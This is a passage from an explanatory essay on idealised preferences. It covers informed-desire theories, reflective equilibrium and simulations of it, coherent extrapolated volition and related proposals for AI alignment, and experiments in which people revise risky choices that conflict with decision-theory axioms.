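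Sobel recalls his own example of an adviser who has experienced all of someone's possible first kisses, and so can no longer experience one as a person who has never kissed anybody. If the adviser lives the possible lives in sequence and remembers them all, the earlier ones affect how the adviser experiences the later ones. Sobel therefore considered an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. His objection, as crazy88 and a co-author explain it, is that suddenly remembering a life from a very different outlook may be nothing like living it, so the adviser could have all the memories and still misjudge them. Sobel also pointed out that a person's outlook changes with age, so the informed versions of someone at 20 and at 60 may give conflicting advice.

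Rosati's version concerns character. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". Each life develops some sensibilities and destroys others, whereas eating liquorice ice cream does not change a person's tastes. An adviser who fully appreciated both lives would need to be so changeable that they had no personality of their own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but does not prove that one is impossible.

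One reply is to compare lives in pairs. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* summarises Stephen Campbell's 2006 thesis, in which an adviser compares every life with every other. The more satisfying life in each pair gets two points and the other gets none, or each gets one if they are too close to call. Suppose there are three lives, and the adviser can't separate X from Y, or Y from Z, but finds X clearly more satisfying than Z. Then X scores three points, Y two and Z one.

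| Life | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |

The totals put X ahead of Y even though the adviser could not tell them apart directly. This works if all lives fall on one scale of satisfaction, which Campbell assumes. But his adviser reports how satisfying a life feels, and a person might prefer a less satisfying life, for example to look after somebody. Comparing lives in pairs also does not help with Rosati's case, because the sympathetic life and the obtuse one are already a pair.

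It may be better to limit what the adviser knows. Norlin suggests an adviser who knows everything the person is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know, and thinks Rosati might accept this. The philosopher Mark Murphy, whom Gwern quotes, also thinks a more modest requirement might escape both Rosati's and Sobel's criticisms. Such an adviser could probably exist. The drawback is that someone who cannot understand a sympathetic life gets an adviser who does not understand it either, so the adviser cannot tell them what they are missing.

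Others deny that an adviser has to live a life to judge it. Gwern cites a 2006 thesis in which Anton Tupa argues that ordinary factual knowledge is enough. A reader of Gwern's post gives the example of Alice, who spends a day reading a good book, and Bob, who spends it being beaten up by angry baboons. Nobody needs to live both days to know which is better. Gwern replies that judging an easy case does not show that every case can be judged. Another reader would accept that some cases cannot be judged, and suggests that if well-informed versions of a person recommend different lives, perhaps neither life is better for that person. This answer is sensible, but it leaves people without guidance on some of their largest choices, such as whether to have children.

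crazy88 and the co-author were interested in these objections because of "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky for an AI to act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. They point out that a definition of someone's good has to be right in every case, whereas a method for an AI only has to be accurate enough. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, from different starting ages and along different paths, who vote and trade with one another. No version has to contain every life. Someone still has to decide which versions get a vote, though. If most of a person's possible lives would drive them mad, a random selection would give the mad versions a majority.

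### When knowledge changes the adviser

Sobel also worried that living thousands of lives and then remembering them might drive the adviser insane. Even a sane adviser, used to such powers, might decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead, much as someone might judge life after a severe brain injury only by what they had lost. One could require the adviser to be sane, but crazy88 and the co-author note that perhaps any adviser who still resembled the person closely enough would go mad.

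Railton anticipated a milder form of the problem. He accepts that informing people can change the interests one is trying to discover, just as reflecting on a preference in a survey tends to change it. He treats this as a reason for caution rather than scepticism. It also helps that he distinguishes the facts about what is good for someone from the advice their fully informed self would give. If the fully informed Lonnie-Plus went mad, his advice would be as unreliable as a broken thermometer, but Lonnie would still be dehydrated.

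That reply is convincing for dehydration because a doctor can check for it without consulting Lonnie-Plus. It is harder to apply to whether Lonnie should become a monk. A doctor cannot look up the answer, and it is unclear how to tell which facts matter without asking how some version of Lonnie would respond to them. If Lonnie-Plus recommends the monastery, people will disagree about whether the knowledge has given him insight or damaged him.

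The adviser may also come to care about different things. In Rosati's example, which Norlin retells, a woman makes her friends uncomfortable by freely pointing out their faults. To understand their discomfort fully, her adviser must feel empathy for them. The woman herself feels none, so she may care as little about what the adviser wants as a person who hates chocolate would care about what an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self wants.

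Sobel replies that a recommendation is not alien to a person just because they do not yet want what it recommends. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream may still love it, and travellers happily ask local people where to eat. These examples work because the person lacks only information and their tastes stay the same. The adviser in Rosati's example has acquired a new capacity for concern, so the comparison is weaker.

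Even so, the tactless woman might wish she were kinder. Rosati thinks the theory cannot make proper use of this wish, because it identifies people with their current motivations, which may conflict with their ideals. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that ideals are among a person's current motivations. If kindness is one of the woman's ideals, the adviser's empathy is closer to what she already wants. If not, she has much less reason to listen, and it would be misleading to call the adviser's wishes her own reflective preferences.

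### Why improve the person at all?

David Enoch's 2005 paper *Why Idealize?* questions the authority of any improved self. Enoch compares improving a person's desires to charging a watch's battery. People charge the battery because the time is independent of what the watch shows, and a charged watch tracks it better. If whatever the watch showed were the right time, there would be no reason to charge it. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for them, Enoch sees no reason to improve the desires first. Anyone who insists on improving them seems to believe in a right answer that does not depend on desires.

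Sobel answers that the improvement does track something independent, namely what the options are really like. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without realising that they are incompatible and would be miserable together. In a sense, she wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would have. Correcting her picture makes her desire more responsive to the actual marriage. Similarly, tasters rinse their mouths between samples so that they respond to each sample's actual flavour, and they can do this without knowing in advance which flavour ought to win.

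This is a good reason to correct false beliefs about the options and to help people imagine them accurately. It does not show that the improved person should also be more coherent, more patient or more sympathetic, since someone with none of those qualities can still see an option exactly as it is. It also supports giving people much less than the complete information in Railton's account, since the woman only needs to know what the marriage would be like.

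Railton gives a psychological reason why the preferences of a person's informed self have authority. Someone who already doubts whether they should want a thing would usually doubt it more if they learned that a well-informed version of them would want them not to want it. That is probably true of many people. Railton accepts that someone who did not care what their informed self wanted might be making no logical mistake. This authority therefore depends on the person's willingness to grant it.

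### Is a second-order desire any better?

If a preference's authority depends on the actual person, it might be simpler to leave out the informed self and ask which desires the person endorses. Harry Frankfurt's second-order volitions, which are desires about which desire should move one to act, appear to identify these. The unwilling addict doesn't want his craving to determine what he does, so he seems to endorse his desire to abstain.

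Watson objected in his 1975 paper *Free Agency* that a second-order desire is only another desire. If an addict wishes to be free of his craving, the fact that the wish is about the craving does not show that the wish reflects what he really wants. He could also be as indifferent to his second-order desires as Frankfurt's "wanton" is to first-order ones. Requiring a third-order desire to endorse the second would raise the same question again. Sobel mentions a similar complaint from Smith's *The Moral Problem*, that if only desires count, it is unclear why a second-order desire should override a stronger one.

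Frankfurt's first answer was that a decisive commitment settles the question at every higher level. Watson thought this arbitrary, because Frankfurt had not explained what gives the commitment its special status. In 1987 Frankfurt compared making such a commitment to checking a sum. A person could keep checking indefinitely, but can reasonably stop once confident that more checking would give the same result. In the 1990s he appealed to satisfaction, which is not a further desire and so needs no further endorsement.

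Frankfurt's later answers explain how reflection can end without being arbitrary, and give a plausible account of what it means to be wholeheartedly behind a motive. But checking one's motives is unlike checking a sum, which has a correct answer that checking can reveal. The woman brought up to think women subordinate could check her motives forever and stay satisfied with them. Frankfurt was mainly asking which motives are a person's own, and wholeheartedness may be enough to settle that. It does not show whether the person would approve of those motives with better information.

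Watson preferred to look at what people judge to be worth doing. The squash player in his original example wants to hit his opponent but sees no value in doing it, so this view explains why the urge does not reflect what he really wants. In 1987, however, Watson admitted that people sometimes wholeheartedly do things they do not judge best, because those things are fun or thrilling. On a Friday, the late-night viewer could think sleep is the better choice and still watch the videos without regret.

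Lewis and Railton face Watson's objection too, since both rely on what people would want to want. They can reply that these second-order desires count because they are well informed. But then the desires get their authority from the information, which again raises Enoch's question about why information should carry authority.

### Choosing the idealisation

Anyone who uses one of these definitions has to choose what information the improved person gets. If the late-night viewer vividly imagines tomorrow's tiredness, they will probably want to stop. If they vividly imagine having an hour to themselves after a late shift, they may want to continue. If they imagine both, the order could affect what they want. Railton suggests that someone's fully informed desires may be definite if a series of small corrections to their beliefs can lead to them, but he calls it "a big 'if'" whether the corrections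 would have the same result in any order. Deciding that the viewer should spend equal time imagining each, or more time on the tiredness, is a judgement about what matters to them.

What counts as an improvement is also a matter of judgement. Piper argues in the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that even Brandt's exercise, which is meant to be value-free, places analysis and self-scrutiny above intuition and spontaneity. Piper does not think this discredits it, because people cannot reason together without some such values. Smith's requirement of unity is more contestable. Overton (1996), reviewing an earlier article by Smith, asks why he himself should care about unifying and justifying all of his desires. A person who likes both solitude and parties may see no need for a principle that covers the two.

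Smith himself describes how hard it is to define good reasoning without assuming which desires ideal reasoners should end up with. In his 1994 book, he excluded people guilty of "group-think" or intellectual arrogance from the ideal reasoners. He now accepts that he could not define either fault without making that assumption.

Somebody also has to approve the choices. If the viewer approves them at midnight, the approval comes from the person whose judgement is in doubt. If an improved version of the viewer approves them, the designer must already have decided what counts as an improvement. If the designer decides on the viewer's behalf, the decision rests on the designer's own values. Joe Carlsmith discusses this circularity in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) and doubts that idealisation can provide a single authoritative standard of what a person should value. He also doubts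 that people's views about how to improve themselves deserve more weight than their views about particular things, such as friends or music. He thinks people can choose how much authority to give to different imagined versions of themselves. The late-night viewer might reasonably listen to a version who knows how lost sleep affects them, and ignore one who no longer understands why anybody enjoys the videos.

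## Would careful reflection lead to a single answer?

If every careful way of thinking led a person to the same views, they would not have to choose between imagined versions of themselves. The best-known account of careful thinking is reflective equilibrium, a state in which someone has adjusted their particular judgements and general principles until they fit together. According to Beisbart and Brun's *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024), Nelson Goodman first proposed the method as a way to justify rules of inference. John Rawls later named it and used it in ethics to defend his theory of justice.

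### How the procedure works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a method that starts with a person's considered judgements, which they make when they are reasonably well informed, are not scared or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. The person looks for principles that would explain these judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise one or the other, and they carry on until all their principles and judgements agree.

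In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person only makes the views they started with more consistent. Rawls and Norman Daniels preferred the wide version, in which the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics, and may revise any judgement. Daniels added that these theories need some independent support. Otherwise someone could invent a theory of human nature to suit their moral views and then cite it as evidence for them.

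Rawls doubted that anyone could fully reach wide reflective equilibrium, since ideally it involves considering every plausible principle and argument. He also accepted that even one person might reach different equilibria depending on the course of their reflection.

### Three judgements that conflict

*On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith's essay, contains a good example. A man called Giovanni believes three things:

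- It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- It is fine to buy an expensive suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Any two of these beliefs are consistent, but all three together are not. Suppose Giovanni considers them one at a time and keeps each one unless it conflicts with those he has already kept. He will then reject whichever he considers last.

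| Belief he considers last | What he ends up believing |
|---|---|
| No relevant difference | He must save the drowning child, but may buy the suit |
| Fine to buy the suit | He must save the drowning child, and must give the money away |
| Wrong to let the child drown | He may buy the suit, and may let the drowning child die |

An AI managing Giovanni's money would act very differently depending on which of these outcomes it took to be his considered view. The last one is appalling but consistent, so consistency alone is a poor test of good reflection.

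People do not usually reflect so mechanically. Carlsmith says that Giovanni would give up the third belief if he had to give up one, in which case the order need not matter. It matters more if he is about equally sure of all three, or if thinking about one makes him surer of it. After an hour imagining the distant child, he might find it hard to believe that distance makes a difference.

Background theories could help. Peter Singer argues that people recoil from pushing someone off a footbridge because they evolved to react to violence up close, and that this reaction deserves little weight. A similar argument might persuade Giovanni to distrust his feeling that nearby children matter more. But he might also read a good defence of special duties to people nearby, and which argument convinces him could depend on which he reads first.

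### Simulated reasoners

In Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, a computer program carries out a narrow version of the procedure. It gives every combination of judgements and theory a score:

score = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness.

Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the judgements. Systematicity is higher when a few principles have many implications, and faithfulness is lower when the person has abandoned judgements they started with. The weights on these three measures, a, s and f, add up to one and are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 in the main examples. The program finds the best theory for the current judgements, then the best judgements for that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. It always stops, because there are finitely many combinations and the score never falls.

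The end point of reflection can depend on chance. In one example, a person starts with five judgements and could adopt either of two incompatible principles. Each principle implies three of the judgements, contradicts one and has no bearing on the other. The two resulting views score equally well, so the program picks one at random. Either way, the person gives up two of their original judgements. When Beisbart and colleagues reversed one of the five judgements, there was a single best view.

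The program reached the highest possible score in 95% of runs from 500 random starting points. It is therefore good at finding a best view, but there may be more than one, and which views count as best depends on the weights. A higher weight on faithfulness makes the person keep more of their original opinions. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method fixes the weights, the weights vary with the topic, or people may choose their own. A designer who used such a program to work out someone's reflective preferences would have to decide how readily that person should change their mind.

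In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated people who consider cases one at a time. When an intuition conflicts with a principle, a person can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle, or become more tolerant of cases that don't quite fit it. Two people with the same starting point can make different choices and both follow the method correctly. The simulated people tended to diverge. Shared intuitions, initial principles and ways of handling conflicts limited the divergence but did not reliably prevent it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter made the conditions favourable to reaching equilibrium, so they expect real people thinking alone to do no better. They suspect that where real communities agree, interaction between their members helped.

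*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) reports the more encouraging result that reflection increased agreement in simulations, although it did not produce a unique answer. The two findings are compatible, because people's views can move closer together and still differ. Neither model can show how often real people would diverge, but both suggest that people who still disagree after reflecting need not have reasoned badly.

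### Order effects in philosophers

Order also affects real people, even professional philosophers. In 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested philosophers on moral puzzles such as the trolley problem. In one version, a bystander saves five people by diverting a runaway trolley towards one person, and in another by pushing someone into its path. The order and framing of the cases affected the philosophers' judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced these effects.

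The reflection in this experiment was only a pause in a questionnaire, which is a weak test of a method that people can practise for years. Defenders of reflective equilibrium also point out that psychology is one of the background theories, so a person who knows about order effects can try to correct for them, for example by considering the cases in both orders. But if they approve of diverting the trolley in one order and not the other, they still have to decide which judgement to keep.

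### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes how an AI could act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Yudkowsky wanted to give a very powerful AI a goal without letting its programmers decide what is good for everyone.

| Clause | What the AI considers | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | What people would want if they had the facts right | Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B |
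| "thought faster" | What they would want after more or better thinking | A week's thought would reveal a much simpler way to reach a banana |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | What they would want if they had the character they aspire to | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but would be horrified by this if he hated less |
| "had grown up farther together" | How they would develop in one another's company | The AI does not model someone deciding alone in a padded cell |
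| "converges rather than diverges" | Which future decisions it cannot yet predict | It leaves those options open |
| "cohere rather than interfere" | How widely, strongly and clearly people hold a wish | A strong, clear wish of 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled wish of 60% |
| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Which of their desires people want it to count | Fred might want it to ignore his hatred |
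| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Whether people would want a different procedure | It can rewrite or replace the whole procedure |

Yudkowsky describes several ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. "Spread" is unpredictability about what the person would want. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. The late-night viewer is muddled if they regret watching but feel deprived when they stop. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, ranging from results they would readily agree with to ones they would find incomprehensible.

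Wishes are coherent when many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and no strong disagreement counters them. The AI needs more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to prevent one. Yudkowsky imagines that humanity's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. That might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not encouraging everyone to fill their lives with them. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the question pending, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. In a later remark, quoted on LessWrong's page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky explains that by "coherent" he means the AI should act on the parts of people's wishes that are coherent, not that their wishes will turn out to be so.

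This caution is sensible, but it is not always clear what leaving options open means. When a video ends, an app must either play another or stop, and either will influence a tired viewer.

Yudkowsky was unsure of much of this. Two days after writing the essay, he decided that the rules for balancing people's wishes might not belong in the AI's first design, because they could make that design too hard to replace with a better one. He also accepted that different starting designs might each lead to a different final procedure that approves of itself, in which case the programmers would have influenced the outcome.

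He recommends a much stricter rule for people helping a friend. They should not extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree, and if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should treat that as final. His reasons are that people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in one another's lives. The first reason applies equally to any AI that cannot reliably predict what its user would think on reflection.

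### Asking one unfamiliar question

Stuart Armstrong takes a more cautious approach in *One-step hypothetical preferences*. The AI estimates how the actual person, rather than an imagined wiser one, would judge an issue they had not considered before. For example, it might estimate whether the person would think a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong calls this method "the very first tentative step" of Yudkowsky's extrapolation.

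The prompt must be short, such as a question from a friend or an email, and it must be the first such prompt in perhaps a week. These limits are meant to change the person as little as possible. The AI could not ask someone every possible question, so it would have to estimate most of the answers.

Armstrong expects the answers to contradict one another depending on phrasing and timing, more often than answers to familiar questions do. When a reader asked whether the questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make up new ones, he replied that they do a bit of both. He thinks the answers would still contain a lot of information, as would the pattern of contradictions.

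This method avoids one source of path dependence, because no question comes after another. But it also never requires the person to reconcile their answers. If an AI asked Giovanni about the drowning child, the suit and the difference between them in separate hypothetical weeks, it could find that he holds all three beliefs, but it would not learn which one he would give up.

### Carlsmith's argument

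Carlsmith argues that there are many ways to idealise a person and that none has authority until somebody chooses it. He imagines a robot called Clippy, whose program contains its only goal, making paperclips. Engineers could make Clippy cleverer and check the program to confirm that the goal had not changed. Nobody can look up a human's values this way, and if a person's values are simply whatever an idealised version of them would value, there is nothing to check the idealisation against.

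Giving the person all the relevant information may not be a neutral choice. Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself, "galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants a world full of light bouncing between tiny machines, admits that he can't explain its appeal, and insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith cannot tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or his values have gone wrong. More information also does not settle how to weigh conflicting values, and learning the same things in a different order might produce a galaxy Joe with different values.

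A person could instead use whichever procedure they now favour. But people can be as torn about how to reflect as about what they want, and they can get it wrong. Some might favour a procedure that fixed their beliefs early and shut out anything that might change them. Asking what procedure they would favour after idealisation is circular. Requiring only that people endorse a procedure after going through it is too weak a test, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

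Extra checking does not solve the problem. Even if ten copies of a person thought about each step for a thousand years, one could still ask why not a hundred copies for a billion years. Carlsmith allows that all the procedures might eventually converge, but he thinks a person could still reject the result. A friend of his worried that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that his friend would not have to adopt that self's values.

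This argument is convincing about authority, but some corrections are not a matter of choice. Someone who mistakes petrol for gin is wrong by their own standards, whichever idealisation anyone prefers.

### Living with several answers

Moral realists, who believe that some moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, can reply that the best procedure is the one that gets closest to those truths. On their view, if two people reach conflicting conclusions, at least one of them is mistaken. T. M. Scanlon suggests going back to where their reflections diverged and asking whether one of them made a worse decision there, which is good advice whether or not realism is true. But realists need to explain why making beliefs fit together should bring those beliefs closer to the truth. Richard Brandt objected that nobody had shown that people's confidence in their initial judgements reflects how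 credible those judgements are. Realism is also easier to believe about whether we should save drowning children than about whether the late-night viewer should value an hour of videos.

Constructivists hold that an answer is right because a suitable procedure leads to it. Rawls claimed objectivity only for limited political purposes. In his later work, he hoped that people with different religions and philosophies would accept the same political principles for different reasons. Idealised versions of a person might likewise agree on a decision for different reasons. Constructivists still have to explain what makes a procedure suitable. Fairness between citizens is a plausible answer in politics, but the viewer's midnight and morning preferences are not separate citizens with claims to fair treatment.

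On a more permissive view, reflection can justify several answers. Scanlon denies that this is relativism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that judging two views equally justified seems no less objective than judging one better justified than the other. Carlsmith writes that his idealised selves might disagree about a great deal, but few, if any, would want to eat as many bricks as possible. Joel Leibo and colleagues, quoted in Moore and Gottlieb's lecture notes, *Alignment*, would stop looking for a hidden value that everyone shares and ask how societies function without one.

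The permissive reply is probably the most useful to someone designing an AI, because the designer then needs to know only where the plausible versions of a person agree. Nearly every version of the late-night viewer would want to know that it is already midnight. The versions may disagree about whether to watch until 1 a.m., and the viewer can decide that. The designer still has to judge which versions are plausible, but this is easier than picking a single version.

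### Reflective equilibrium for language models

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) proposes treating language model alignment as a search for wide reflective equilibrium. The proposal concerns the principles a model should follow with everyone, rather than one user's preferences. Brophy likens raw training data to people's unfiltered moral reactions, human ratings of model outputs to considered judgements, and the model's learned behaviour to moral principles. He assigns the reflecting to the designers because he does not think language models hold beliefs or endorse principles as people do.

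Brophy's main example is Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. He objected in 2025 that the principles were used to correct the model's answers, but the answers did not lead to changes in the principles. He wants revision in both directions. Software would measure how well a model's judgements, its constitution and broader ethical theories fit together, and people would review the constitution when conflicts persisted.

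Brophy acknowledges that this process could produce several incompatible constitutions. He suggests comparing them by criteria such as explanatory power and simplicity, looking for principles they share, and perhaps leaving the choice to democratic deliberation. He does not say how much weight each criterion should have, although in Beisbart and colleagues' model the weights can change the result. He also lists constitutions under both moral principles and background theories, without settling how readily designers should revise them. He describes his technical mechanisms as preliminary. If testers found that a constitution forbade an answer most people consider harmless, one company might change the rule and another might decide that most people are wrong, and both could say they were following Brophy's method.

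## What do people do when shown that their choices conflict?

To find out which of his three conflicting beliefs Giovanni would give up, we could show him the conflict and ask. Economists have turned this into an elicitation procedure. They collect a person's choices, point out where those choices conflict with one another or with a rule the person accepts, and let the person revise the choices, the rule or neither. This is similar to reflective equilibrium on a small scale, and unlike preference purification, it leaves any correction to the person. Most of the experiments use gambles, because decision theory has exact rules for choosing between them.

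### Four rules for choosing between gambles

Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people about three gambles in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). "Black" gives a 20% chance of $10, "grey" a 40% chance of $6 and "white" a 20% chance of $7, and otherwise each pays nothing. These gambles can illustrate the four main rules, which economists call axioms.

| Rule | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Never take a gamble when another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every amount, and a better chance of reaching some | Choose black over white, because the chance is the same and the prize is larger |
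| Transitivity | Anyone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C | Someone who picks grey over black, and black over white, should pick grey over white |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Removing an option the person did not choose should not change the choice | Someone who picks black from all three should still pick black when white is gone |
| Independence | Mixing both gambles with the same third thing, in the same proportion, should not change the choice | Someone who picks grey over black should still do so if a coin flip decides between the chosen gamble and a fixed $5 |

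Independence is the hardest to apply because experimenters usually show only the final percentages. With the coin flip, grey becomes a 20% chance of $6, a 50% chance of $5 and a 30% chance of nothing. Black becomes a 10% chance of $10, a 50% chance of $5 and a 40% chance of nothing. Someone could easily switch to black without noticing that this is the old question with a coin flip added.

A person who follows these rules and meets a few technical conditions chooses as if they had scored every outcome and picked the gamble with the highest average score. Representing someone's preferences in an AI system with a reward function over outcomes assumes that they choose this way.

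Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether a reasonable person would want to follow the independence axiom. In a common version of a problem posed by Maurice Allais, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

| Ticket | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | nothing | $1 million | nothing |
| 2–11 | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| 12–100 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing | nothing |

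Many people choose A over B, but D over C. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. On the other tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. By independence, anyone who picks A over B should therefore pick C over D. But turning down a certain million and ending up with nothing would be painful, which seems a good reason to take A. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, also violated independence when Allais questioned him. He then reversed one of his choices and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error".

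### Arguments on paper

The early experiments tested whether other people would follow Savage. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports that in 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed the rules with business executives for about half an hour and then let them revise their choices. Most choices followed the rules, either from the start or after the discussion, but later researchers worried that he had unintentionally steered the executives.

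In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of conversation. They gave 29 people problems like Allais's, showed them arguments about their answers and let them choose again. Few changed their choices, and many continued to break independence. In a second experiment, people read an argument for each side before choosing. They rated the argument against independence as more convincing, yet in Allais's problem most of them followed independence anyway. The choices were hypothetical, and 29 people are too few to settle much.

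### Reconsidering retirement gambles

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 students at Cornell University to imagine investments that would determine their yearly income in retirement. In one version, a safe investment at age 35 paid $100,000 a year in retirement. A risky one could go up or down, and was followed by another choice between safe and risky at age 50. The researchers call the students' first answers "untutored" choices and their answers after revision "reconsidered" choices. They expect reconsidered choices to be closer to what people would want after full deliberation, and cite Railton and Smith for the view that such preferences matter.

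The students saw the same investments in seven formats, including a decision tree, a two-stage gamble and a single list of percentages. Benjamin and colleagues broke independence into six simpler rules instead of explaining it, with each rule requiring the same choice in two of the formats. When a student's choices in two such formats differed, the software showed both and asked whether the situations differed enough to justify different choices. The student could change one choice to match the other, keep both or reverse both.

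To check whether students changed their answers just because they were asked again, the software also showed them pairs of choices that already agreed. The 237 students who later returned for a second session aligned clashing choices 46% of the time but changed matching ones only 2% of the time. Over the two sessions, their clashes between formats fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and their violations of transitivity fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

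The exception among the six rules was that people should make the same later choice whether or not they had to turn down a safe option to get there. Students broke this rule in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. Giving up a sure $100,000 might reasonably affect how someone feels about the next risk. Benjamin and colleagues tested a model in which it makes people bolder, but about as many students became more cautious as became bolder. The violations may reflect what some students really wanted, though it is unclear why they wanted it.

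The researchers also found that students did not revise towards the answers they had given in any one format, even the simplest. If they had, a designer could ask the question in that format and skip the revision.

### Letting people choose their own rules

In the first of three stages, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested which rules people accept. They showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, each rule as a picture with coloured circles in place of gambles. Participants decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that the decision could affect what they earned. Besides the four rules above, the study included "consistency" and "branch independence". Consistency means giving the same answer when a question is repeated, so breaking it is a form of response instability. Branch independence is closely related to independence.

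People might let a rule choose for them out of laziness or respect for the experimenters, so Nielsen and Rehbeck added six "control axioms", each the opposite of a real rule. One control axiom picks C over A for somebody who prefers A to B and B to C. On average, about 85% of people selected each real rule and about 10% each opposite.

In the second stage, people chose between gambles that had led participants in earlier studies to make mistakes. Accepting a rule did not help them follow it. They broke a rule 30% of the time if they had selected it and 24% of the time if they had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

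In the third stage, people saw each clash between their choices and a rule they had selected. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

| Rule | Clashes | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
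| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six real rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All control axioms | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

When people resolved a clash with a real rule, they usually changed their choices, but when they resolved one with a control axiom, they usually dropped the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of the real rules are mistakes by people's own standards, but they do not claim this of violations in general.

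Dominance was the most popular rule, selected by 90% of people, yet 85% of those people broke it at least once, and they corrected only 29% of the clashes. They probably did not see how the rule applied, even with an explanation on the screen, since it is unlikely that so many had a considered reason for taking a worse gamble. If so, people can leave a choice unrevised without having thought it through.

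Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence online with 500 people. When participants' choices conflicted with this rule, they changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time. They changed their choices to fit the opposite rule equally often, so their revisions are poor evidence that they found independence appealing.

### Which rules do people revise towards?

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one rule at a time. The original average gave more weight to rules with more test questions and to people with more clashes. After correcting for this, Bayle and colleagues found that people revised towards the real rule clearly more often than towards its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. The data don't allow a useful comparison for the consistency rule, though, because they contain only seven clashes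 with its opposite.

They then ran a new preregistered online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. People who had selected and broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. This confirms the effect, but it was much smaller than in the original laboratory data, where the figures were 71% and 17%. In the new experiment, 78% of people selected the rule and 51% selected its opposite, so many were probably confused or not paying much attention.

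Support for the independence rule has been weaker. Bayle and colleagues cite two recent studies by Humphrey and Kruse, who repeated Slovic and Tversky's approach with larger samples. As in the earlier work, people still violated the rule after reading arguments for it.

Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for this. People may reject independence, or the rule may be too complex for them to notice when they violate it. The Cornell experiment favours the second explanation, because violations of most of the simpler rules fell once students saw both formats together. But unlike Slovic and Tversky's participants, those students never read an argument for breaking a rule. Benjamin and colleagues make a similar criticism of Nielsen and Rehbeck's design. They argue that a simple rule looks attractive in the abstract, when nothing on the screen reminds people of the regret that might lead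 them to break it.

### Are most violations intentional?

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design to meet such criticisms. They dropped the control axioms because absurd rules might make the real ones look better by comparison, and they called the rules "choice assistants". Participants could revise any of their choices, whether or not they had accepted a rule or broken it. They also presented the gambles in a way that made regret easy to imagine, as in this example.

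| Chance of each column | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

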